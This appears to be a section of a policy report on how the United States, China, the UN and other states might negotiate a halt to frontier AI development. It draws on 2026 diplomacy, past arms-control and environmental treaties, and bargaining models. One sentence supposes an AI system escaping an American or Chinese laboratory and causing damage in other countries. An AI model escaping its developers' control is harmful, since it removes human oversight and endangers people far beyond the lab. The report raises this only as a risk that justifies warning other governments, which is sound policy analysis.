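The two sides have not settled on a name for the technology. The White House said that both had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. This could cause trouble in a treaty. MIRI and other groups use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, whereas the Trump administration now uses it for AI in general. A ban on developing "superintelligence"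 would be narrow under the first definition and impossibly broad under the second.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November, said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. He did not propose limits on training. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

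### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the same day they held talks with Putin on nuclear arms. After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

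The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions or the new dialogue, but it reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which might later include AI.

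| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump and Bessent spoke of guardrails and best practices in interviews | The two governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions, and AI must not be autonomous in major military actions | AI must always remain under human control |

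The September accounts differ only in terminology, so the dialogue and the channel are fairly well supported. The evidence for the military understanding comes mainly from Bessent's interview. His two sentences on it differ slightly in scope, since one covers any military decision and the other only major actions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

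The understanding also has little to do with a halt. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile launch while its companies trained increasingly capable models. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said after the trip that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

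The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Trade will probably take up much of their time. They have to finish a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so the summit is unlikely to produce a wider text on AI.

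### A technical exchange rather than arms control

Some specialists think the US–China dialogue should stay modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two sides exchange technical practices without negotiating over them, rather than pursue something like an arms control deal. Their agenda would cover cyberattacks, AI that helps people make weapons, and unreliable systems, but leave out export controls, policy on openly released models, and Chinese access to American models. They also want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts.

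This is close to what Bessent described in November, and it has a good chance of lasting because neither government has to give anything up. But a halt agreement would have to cover the subjects MacCarthy and Schonander leave out, including chip supplies, which determine who can train a frontier model, and open model releases, which no treaty can reverse. The dialogue could therefore run successfully for years without reaching the hardest parts of a halt agreement.

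It could still make a later agreement quicker to reach. Shared tests would help the parties agree on when a model had become too capable, and officials who already knew each other could draft faster. But the two powers have not begun negotiating a treaty, and neither has published a proposal to limit frontier AI that the other could accept or reject.

### The UN Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

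The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a resolution that followed the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments from 2024. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every member state had the right to attend, 163 countries sent delegations, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

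ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) describes a mandate to exchange best practices, share national experiences and "build common approaches". It stresses that developing countries take part as full participants, not observers. The mandate does not include authority to negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly would have to adopt a new resolution to start work on an agreement to halt AI development, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

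The session ended with a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The summary's main themes are gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. It also records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills in developing countries. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

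The consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore came to the UN wanting more AI, and a halt would require them to accept less, at least at the frontier. In a universal negotiation, they would probably want computing power and access to existing models in return, much as developing countries wanted technology and money under the Montreal Protocol. Bargaining over this would slow a multilateral text, but a two-power draft that left it out would face the same demand when it opened for accession.

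The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on the earlier expert panel on AGI, and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, published the week before the Geneva session, the panel warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late.

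That is a strong argument for preparing a halt in advance, but the panel does not make it. Tanner and colleagues explain that the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The decision is sensible and might make the panel more useful to a standby agreement. If the parties wanted outside scientists to judge whether a trigger had been met, they would want people who had not campaigned for or against a halt. To take on that role, the panel would need a new mandate and access to unreleased models, which neither power has offered it.

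Some people at a forum that Tanner and colleagues organised in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems. Others were more hopeful, and saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. One speaker said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra.

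### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN has spent much longer on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on them. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding.

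If the experts finish on time, they will have a text about 15 years after the discussions began, which is longer than even the Chemical Weapons Convention took, and states would still have to ratify it.

The consensus rule only partly explains the slow progress. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Under majority voting, the other governments could have written a treaty years ago, but the states with the most advanced weapons might have ignored it. The case shows how slowly a consensus body moves when powerful members do not want the result. The test-ban talks went much faster under the same rule because nearly all the important states wanted a treaty by then.

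Two days earlier, Trump and Xi reached an oral understanding on part of the same subject in a one-hour meeting. Their officials had probably prepared it beforehand, but the difference in speed is still striking. However, the understanding has no published text, definitions or checks. The Geneva experts will have to produce all three, and two delegations would also have needed more than an hour to do that.

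### Where each power wants to negotiate

The Trump administration is willing to talk to China but opposes international control of AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Moneycontrol's *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026) reports that Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence. At the UN session in July, an adviser from Kratsios's office spoke for the United States about adoption and economic growth.

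The resistance was already present under Biden. Geopolitechs points out that after the 2024 talks, Washington did not endorse a central role for the UN and avoided words like "rules" and "standards". A new president might therefore be more interested in safety but still unwilling to negotiate at the UN.

This seems to favour the bilateral-first route, but only for its first stage. Kratsios's objection might not apply to a pact between two governments. Once they opened it to other countries, with an international inspectorate and a governing council, it would look much like the global governance he rejects. An American government that held this view might draft a pact with China and then refuse the institutions needed to extend it to others.

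China officially prefers the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative gives the UN the central role and asks for rules based on "broad consensus" rather than the wishes of a small group of countries. China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai.

The new organisation is an unlikely place to write a halt agreement. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in their forum observed that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. It also presents China as a partner that helps other countries develop AI, which would make it awkward to use the organisation to ask those countries to stop.

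The United States has its own grouping, the supply-chain initiative Pax Silica. At a Pax Silica summit in June, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Several people at the same forum worried that the two groupings would split AI governance into rival camps. In a universal negotiation on a halt, many smaller states might then follow the power that supplies their chips or models.

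### Would China accept a two-power text?

China's support for the UN does not seem to prevent it from making bilateral arrangements with Washington. In 2026 it agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, and it announced the dialogue in May, before the White House did. The foreign ministry justified this by saying that the two countries, as "leading AI powers", needed to work together for everyone's benefit.

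Chinese policy experts have encouraged such talks. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February, and that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. A commentary published by Fudan University (2026) describes the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argue that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries need to find red lines that both can accept. They also suggest joint work on global governance outside the military field. These experts do not speak for the government, but they probably would not all encourage bilateral talks if Beijing objected to them on principle.

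China's history with arms control fits this reading. It rejected the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the INF ban, which other powers had written. Under an AI agreement with the United States, China would be an original party with a say over every clause.

The terms of an agreement are a much greater obstacle than the forum for negotiating it. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and the heads of several other American AI companies supported him. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, explains why Beijing was hostile. Amodei proposed the slowdown together with tighter export controls, to keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry called the idea fearmongering. García Herrero thinks China is catching up and can add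 electricity for data centres faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would hold China back just as its advantages began to matter.

Chinese commentators are suspicious of American motives more generally. Asia Times (2026) describes a view in state media that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Beijing might prefer a standby agreement to an immediate slowdown, because China could keep catching up until the halt was activated. The United States might like it less for the same reason.

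Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington should consider loosening export controls on chips in return for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory. This trade would give China a reason to sign, but the extra chips would make a halt harder to enforce if the deal later collapsed. The consultant Paul Triolo warns that a public strategy of denying China technology will make technical safety talks harder. In November the United States tightened its controls instead.

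China is therefore most likely to accept a text that it negotiates with Washington and then presents at the UN. Beijing could then say that it had respected the UN's central role. The United States would have to tolerate a debate in the General Assembly, which might be easier if the Assembly only commended the text, as it did with the NPT.

### Objections from the states left out

European critics complain that the United States and China are deciding matters that affect everyone. García Herrero calls this an "N-2 problem", in which all but two countries are left out of the conversation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed a slower pace for AI on 16 September, and eight EU members backed a call at the General Assembly for control of frontier models. García Herrero sees no sign that either affected the summit a week later.

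She expects the United States and China to manage their own incidents, each with a group of followers, while the EU regulates products it does not make. Her argument concerns competence as well as fairness. European law already provides for model evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds, all of which the two powers would have to work out for a halt. If they drafted the agreement alone, they would benefit less from Europe's experience.

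García Herrero may underestimate Europe's influence, however. She argues that rules without leverage achieve little, but Europe has leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines. These would help it in any halt that worked by controlling chip production, though not much in a dialogue on testing methods.

Writers outside Europe make a similar complaint. Vashistha, who leads an AI initiative at Cornell University, objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The ITU, a UN agency, argues that the countries most exposed to the consequences of AI have had the least influence on the rules. India complained of unequal treatment in the NPT and test-ban talks, and could do so again over an AI text from Washington and Beijing. It now hopes to build advanced AI of its own.

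Supporters of the bilateral-first route usually reply that the United States and China hold most of the capability. "Other nations are in it, but mostly it is the two of us," Trump told Fox News in May. The UN's own panel also found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and everyone else the remaining 10%. If those two do not agree to stop, an agreement among the other 191 UN members will not halt AI development.

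This is a good reason for the United States and China to talk, and nearly a sufficient one for them to set up an incident channel. It is a weaker reason for them to write a halt agreement alone, because a halt would also need the chip suppliers, which the panel's figures leave out.

Even the incident channel leaves out other governments, which could reasonably object. An AI system that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory might cause damage in Brazil or Germany, but the September agreement doesn't commit the two powers to warning either country. They could extend the alerts to other governments with little difficulty, without waiting for a treaty.

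## What the cases show about speed, holdouts and legitimacy

Nine past agreements, each made by one of the three routes or a mixture of them, give some evidence of how the routes perform. In the table, the time for talks runs from the start of serious negotiations to an agreed text, and the time to entry into force runs from signature or adoption.

| Agreement | Who wrote the text | Years of talks | Years to entry into force | Main holdouts | Main complaint |
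|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 5 | 0.2 | France, China | It left existing arsenals alone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union, then a committee and the UN | 3 | 1.7 | India, Pakistan, Israel | It created two classes of member |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States and Soviet Union | 6, with a break | 0.5 | China and others, invited in 2007 | Outsiders would give up more than the two powers |
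| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mostly rich countries, in UN-led talks | 2.5 | 1.3 | China and India, until 1991 and 1992 | Rich countries had caused the damage and should pay |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Geneva conference, about 40 states | 12 | 4.3 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | None that many states shared |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Geneva conference, up to 61 states | 2.7 | Not in force | Nine of the 44 listed states | It set no timetable for nuclear disarmament |
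| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Five governments, after work by a group of 28 | 2 | Never legally binding | Six states, including Bolivia and Tuvalu | A few leaders wrote it in private |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | All parties to the UN climate convention | 4 | 0.9 | United States, which left twice | Its targets were too weak |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | States without nuclear weapons | 0.3 | 3.5 | All nine nuclear-armed states | Nuclear powers called it unrealistic |

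The number of negotiators does not predict how long talks take. More than 120 governments finished negotiating the nuclear weapons prohibition treaty in under four months, while three powers took five years to agree on a partial test ban. Holdouts are easier to predict because, except at Copenhagen, they were mostly states with a lot to give up, regardless of who wrote the text.

These nine agreements are famous and well documented rather than a random sample, and they exclude talks that collapsed without a text, which makes every route look better than it is. The subject also influenced who negotiated. Two governments could write the INF Treaty alone because it dealt with their own missiles, whereas dozens of countries could make chemical weapons. If easier subjects attract smaller groups, small groups will look faster than they would be on a hard subject such as AI. Columbia SIPA's *Who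 Joins the Club?* makes a similar point about international organisations, where governments manipulate the membership rules for political reasons.

### Group size and speed

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups tend to fail to provide things that benefit everyone. Each member gets only a small share of the benefit from its own effort, and the others may not notice if it does nothing. Many scholars concluded that international cooperation needs one dominant country to organise it. Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, replied in 1985 that a few large states could organise it together.

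Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, concluded that the large organisations founded after 1945 often worked by relying on a few great powers to settle the main questions among themselves, inside institutions open to nearly every state. On this view, most successful multilateral talks include a smaller negotiation among a few states, and the choice between bilateral-first and multilateral-first routes is partly a choice about when other states get to see it.

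Trade talks provide better statistics than arms control because there have been many more of them. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements, which took 28 months on average. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of countries cuts the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36%, and that going from two countries to 20 cuts it by 77%. Talks between countries in different regions were also about half as likely to finish in a given month, a disadvantage that talks between the United States and China would share.

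Rounds of global trade talks also grew longer, from six months with 23 participants in 1947 to 91 months with 123 participants by 1994. This is weaker evidence that adding participants slows talks, since the later rounds took on harder subjects than tariffs. A round with 38 participants in 1950–51 took only seven months, while one with 26 participants ten years later took 22 months.

*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* also recommends bilateral talks to governments that want a quick result, but finds that agreements with more far-reaching provisions take longer. A halt on frontier AI would be very far-reaching, so even talks between two countries would probably take longer than average.

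Who makes the first proposal may also affect how long talks take. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, examined negotiations for 168 agreements. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer, while talks on other subjects were shorter. The delay in security talks may arise because such organisations step in when governments are already stuck. Still, it is a reason for states that want a halt agreement to table a draft themselves rather than ask a UN body to prepare one.

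Simple arithmetic seems to make a strong case for small groups. Suppose that every necessary signatory has an 80% chance of accepting a text, and that each decides independently. The chance that all *n* of them accept is

$$0.8^n$$

This is 64% for two states and only about 1% for 20. But the calculation is misleading in several ways.

A halt needs more than two states on any route. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six agree is $0.8^6$, or 26%. The bilateral route only postpones the last four decisions until after Washington and Beijing have signed.

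States also don't decide independently. If the United States and China both accepted, most other governments would find it much harder to refuse. If 18 others would then each have a 99% chance of accepting, the chance that all 20 accept would rise from 1% to 53%.

Voting changes the result even more. If 14 of 20 states can adopt a text and each has an 80% chance of supporting it, the text passes 91% of the time, compared with 64% when two states must both agree. However, a vote only adopts the wording, and the outvoted states can refuse to ratify.

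Finally, an 80% chance of accepting is probably much too high for two rivals. If the United States and China each had a 30% chance of accepting, the chance that both would accept is 9%. If twenty friendly governments each had a 95% chance, the chance that all would accept is 36%. The three-power talks from 1958 to 1962 failed because of distrust over inspections, even though only three delegations took part.

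The small-group advantage therefore applies mainly to bargaining over the wording once the main powers want a deal, and it doesn't carry over to ratification. In KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, 29 treaties on intellectual property needed a median of five states to enter into force and took a median of 3.6 years to do so. The 21 other agreements needed a median of 20 states but took a median of only 1.9 years. Large numbers of governments can ratify quickly when they care about the subject.

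### Starting with the most committed states

Some scholars favour small groups of states because such groups can agree on stricter rules. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that an agreement should begin with the governments most willing to cooperate and admit others as they become more willing.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning for starting with a small group using an example of 11 countries that vote on a single shared pollution limit. If the countries are ranked from strictest to most lenient, the middle country's preferred limit wins a majority. When all 11 vote, that is the sixth country's choice. If only the five strictest form the group, it is the third country's choice, which is tougher. The group can then admit other countries once they can accept a limit close to that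 one.

The history of world trade rules fits this argument. According to *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), increased trade most when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined, until it was too small to detect.

Gilligan objects that the trade-off exists only because the model makes every country accept the same limit. Many treaties don't require this. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and the Kyoto Protocol set individual emission targets for rich countries. When obligations can differ, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without weakening other states' obligations, so leaving it out only reduces cooperation.

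An AI halt falls between these two cases. The limit on new models would have to be nearly the same for every country, so the trade-off would apply there. But payments, inspection arrangements and access to existing models could vary, so negotiators could offer a reluctant state better terms on these without raising the limit.

The argument for starting with committed states doesn't support starting with Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi have both rebuffed calls for a slowdown, so their governments are currently among the least committed. A group chosen for its willingness to halt AI would be more like the middle-power coalition that Amadori, Miotti and colleagues propose. That group could write a strict agreement, but its members would have little frontier development to stop.

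Supporters of small groups usually promise to let others in later. Naím, who champions what he calls minilateralism, would admit any country "willing to play by the rules agreed upon by the original group". Latecomers often resent this condition because the early members have written rules that suit themselves. In 1970 the six founders of the European Community agreed on equal access to one another's fishing waters, just as four countries with richer waters were applying to join. Norway's voters rejected membership two years later, partly because of the fishing rules.

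Starting with a small group can also seem more necessary than it is. Falkner (2015) reviewed the views of the many analysts who wanted a small club to replace or supplement the UN climate talks because they doubted that all countries could agree on an effective response. Nearly 200 parties adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, though its weak targets suggest that the analysts were at least partly right.

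### What it takes to bring in a holdout

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, starts from the fact that a sovereign state can always stay out of a treaty. Full participation is therefore stable only if no country would do better outside. For a possible holdout, this means that

$$s + p > g$$

where *s* is the penalty for staying out, *p* is the payment for joining and *g* is what the country would gain by staying out. Verdier's model of the NPT has much the same structure.

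Suppose a country expects to gain $10 billion a year by developing AI while others have stopped, and that losing access to foreign chips would cost it $6 billion. It will join only if the members pay it more than $4 billion. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the suppliers will cut it off, the expected penalty falls to $3 billion and the members would have to pay it more than $7 billion.

The penalty therefore has to be believable as well as large. Barrett's later article on climate treaties gives the example of American tariffs on imported steel, which a WTO panel found illegal. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state, less than a year before a presidential election. The United States removed its tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett warns that very strong trade restrictions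 may lack both credibility and legitimacy. This would be a problem for a chip embargo that two powers designed and four other governments had to carry out.

Holdouts can also enable other countries to demand more concessions. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land before they would ratify. They got it, which brought them into the treaty but weakened it. If an important chip supplier refused to join an AI halt, the remaining suppliers could similarly demand more, because the agreement would depend more heavily on each of them.

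In principle, members could also threaten to stop cooperating if anyone left. Barrett's 1998 model shows why this rarely works in large groups. Each country that cooperates pays a cost *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit *d*. The threat is believable only if the remaining countries would really be better off giving up. In the simplest version of the model, full cooperation among *N* countries is worthwhile and stable only if

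$$\frac{c}{d} < N \leq 1 + \frac{c}{d}$$

Suppose that cooperating costs a country 10 and gives every country a benefit of 4. If three countries cooperate, each receives 12 and pays 10, a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing. If four countries cooperate, each gains 6. But if one leaves, the other three still gain 2 each and would carry on, while the one that left receives 12 and pays nothing. Each of the four therefore does better by leaving, so cooperation among four would not last. If the benefit were only 0.05, about 200 countries could cooperate, but each would gain almost nothing. Barrett concludes that worldwide cooperation sustains itself only when there is little to gain from it.

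This conclusion may be too pessimistic for an AI halt. In the model, each cooperating country adds the same benefit, whereas one capable outsider could destroy most of the value of a halt. Members would have much less reason to continue if a capable country stayed out, so their threat to resume development would be more believable. A country that preferred a worldwide halt to a worldwide race might therefore join. The threat would not persuade a country that wanted a race because it expected to win.

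*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers in which each deters cheating by threatening to restart. One version assumes that an unrestrained race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government that believed this would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat would not be credible for the first six months of the pause. Greater fear of AI therefore makes governments want a halt more, but also makes their threats to abandon it less convincing. This makes chip controls and payments more useful than the threat of a new race.

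### How long two powers could halt alone

A halt by only the United States and China would work for only a limited time, because other countries would go on developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimated this time at "a couple of years" in 2025 and noted that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence. The estimate is worth checking because it determines how quickly the two powers would have to bring other countries in.

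Gan explains why catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. If *L* is the lead in months and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the start, the time to catch up is roughly

$$T = L \times \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

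If about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying, *u* is 4 and the catch-up time is twice the lead. A country six months behind would need about 12 months.

Gan applies this formula to the second AI power, but it also works for a third country if both leaders stop. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral's model of May 2025 was about seven months behind the American frontier, so France would need roughly 14 months to catch up. A country 12 months behind would need about 24. These figures assume that a small developer could keep up its pace of research, which is doubtful without much more computing power.

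Another way to estimate the deadline is to look at computing power directly. Suppose that the best existing model needed *R* times as much computing power as an outsider can now use for training. If the outsider's computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, and better methods make each chip *e* times as productive, the outsider catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g + \ln e}$$

years. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so *g* is 4. The table gives the results for two possible rates of improvement in methods, with and without new chips.

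| Outsider's starting computing power | Yearly improvement in methods | Months to catch up if computing power keeps growing | Months to catch up with no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of what it needs | Threefold | 11 | 25 |
| One tenth of what it needs | Sixfold | 9 | 15 |
| One hundredth of what it needs | Threefold | 22 | 50 |
| One hundredth of what it needs | Sixfold | 17 | 31 |

These are rough calculations rather than forecasts. Most AI research takes place in the United States and China, so methods would probably improve more slowly if both countries stopped. But some of their researchers could move abroad, and openly released models would still help outsiders. Together, the two approaches suggest a deadline of one to two years, or longer if the chip suppliers cut off outsiders early, which roughly doubles the time available in the table. The suppliers' cooperation would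 therefore matter most in the first months.

In the past treaties studied here, important holdouts rarely joined quickly. China took 45 months to join the Montreal Protocol, and West Germany, Italy and Japan took more than six years to join the NPT. Similar holdouts would probably have joined too late for a two-power halt that began as soon as it was signed.

A standby agreement has an advantage here, because the countdown to the deadline starts only when the parties activate the halt. They could spend several years persuading other states to join while development continued. Those states would also give up less by joining at that stage, though they might feel less urgency.

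The agreement between the two powers could weaken too. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheated later could catch up faster. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The other side would have less time to respond, so it would need more monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, the monitoring starts to cost more than either government gains after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not predictions. But limits on new chips would help the two powers trust each other as well as hold back outsiders.

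The danger is greater when the two sides are nearly equal. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. American chip export controls would therefore give the United States more time to respond to Chinese cheating, but they also make China less willing to talk.

### Procedure, duties and benefits

A state that calls a treaty unfair may object to how other governments wrote it, to duties that fall unequally, or to getting too little in return. A negotiator has to know which objection it has, because a year of consultation will not satisfy a government that objects to the duties.

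Copenhagen is the clearest case of anger about procedure, since all the opponents except Bolivia accepted similar terms a year later, after a more open process. India also resented the last-minute change to the test-ban text, but it would probably have refused the treaty anyway.

Unequal duties caused more lasting refusals. They were India's main complaint about the NPT, and France and China made a similar one about the 1963 test ban. All three governments also had strong military reasons to refuse, so fairer rules alone might not have changed their minds. But India's complaint has lasted more than half a century, far longer than the anger at Copenhagen.

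China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol mainly over benefits, and money and technology largely resolved their objection. This kind of objection seems the easiest to deal with, if somebody is willing to pay.

Larger samples also suggest procedure has a limited effect. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, studied 52 treaties from 1990 to 2005 that were open to all states. They expected diplomats who had helped write a text to become attached to it and urge their governments to sign. For a smaller set of prominent treaties, each extra delegate a state sent to the talks made that state 1.5 to 5.3% more likely to sign, depending on which other factors they controlled for. They found no reliable effect on ratification, which depends more on parliaments and domestic politics.

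Elsig and Milewicz illustrate the attachment with the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. One Brazilian negotiator was pleased to find an article that matched his instructions almost word for word, although his delegation had hesitated to propose it. States that send large delegations may care more about a treaty to begin with, and Elsig and Milewicz controlled for wealth and power, which only partly rules this out. Even so, the finding suggests that wide consultation would help get states to sign an AI halt agreement, but would do much less to get it through the US Senate or the Dutch parliament.

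Duties are likely to be the hardest problem for an AI halt, because the two powers would keep the best existing systems. Other countries might accept this if they could use those systems on reliable terms, but a government that wants to build its own frontier systems, such as India's, might not.

### Designs that combine the routes

The United States and China could write a first draft and consult other states before finishing it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the NPT. To get more out of the consultation, Washington and Beijing could circulate an outline that left several articles open, such as those on accession, access to existing models and export controls. The chip suppliers could then write some of the terms that apply to them. If the two powers showed other states only a finished text, as happened at Copenhagen, they would save a few months but probably lose more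 time later.

Consultation might also make it harder for the two powers to agree. Both would have to accept each concession to a third country, and either could use other states' objections as an excuse to reopen terms it disliked. It would be safer for the two powers to settle the central limit and the rules for activation between themselves and leave the rest open.

A participation threshold based on shares of computing power, like the Montreal Protocol's rule for CFCs, would keep minor states from bringing the agreement into force by themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that fewer governments must take part if computing power is concentrated, for example through export controls. The paper also describes the chip supply chain as narrow enough to monitor.

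But measuring the shares would be difficult. Developers can increasingly spread a training run over several sites, so inspectors might have to count chips in fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the technical methods they describe need years of research. The negotiators would also have to decide whether to count chips by owner or by location, and find a way to count smuggled chips that no government admits to having.

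Giving supply-chain states seats on the governing council is probably the easiest way to make them partners. But if the council decided by consensus, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, each new member would have a veto.

Suppose that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined the United States and China on a council, and that each of the five had an 80% chance of voting to activate a halt when the danger was real. Under consensus, all five would agree only 33% of the time. If activation needed both powers and any two of the three suppliers, it would succeed 57% of the time, not much lower than the 64% for the two powers alone. Two suppliers together could block a decision, but no single supplier could. This arrangement would still leave out Taiwan.

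Washington and Beijing might prefer to activate a halt without anyone else's approval. The agreement could let them do so for their own companies but require the suppliers' votes to extend the halt to other members. The suppliers would then have influence over the part of the agreement that affects them most, but they could not stop the two powers from halting their own development.

### A Security Council resolution that binds every state

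A treaty binds only the states that join it, but the UN Security Council can bind all UN members, because they promised in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. In theory, this is the quickest way to bind holdouts.

The closest precedent is resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. It obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. President George W. Bush had called for such a resolution in September 2003, so it took about seven months, far less time than most of the treaties above took.

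Its supporters argued that existing treaties left a dangerous gap. Those treaties dealt mainly with what governments did, while the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a private network that sold nuclear technology to several countries. A new treaty would have taken years, and the states where smugglers operated might never have joined.

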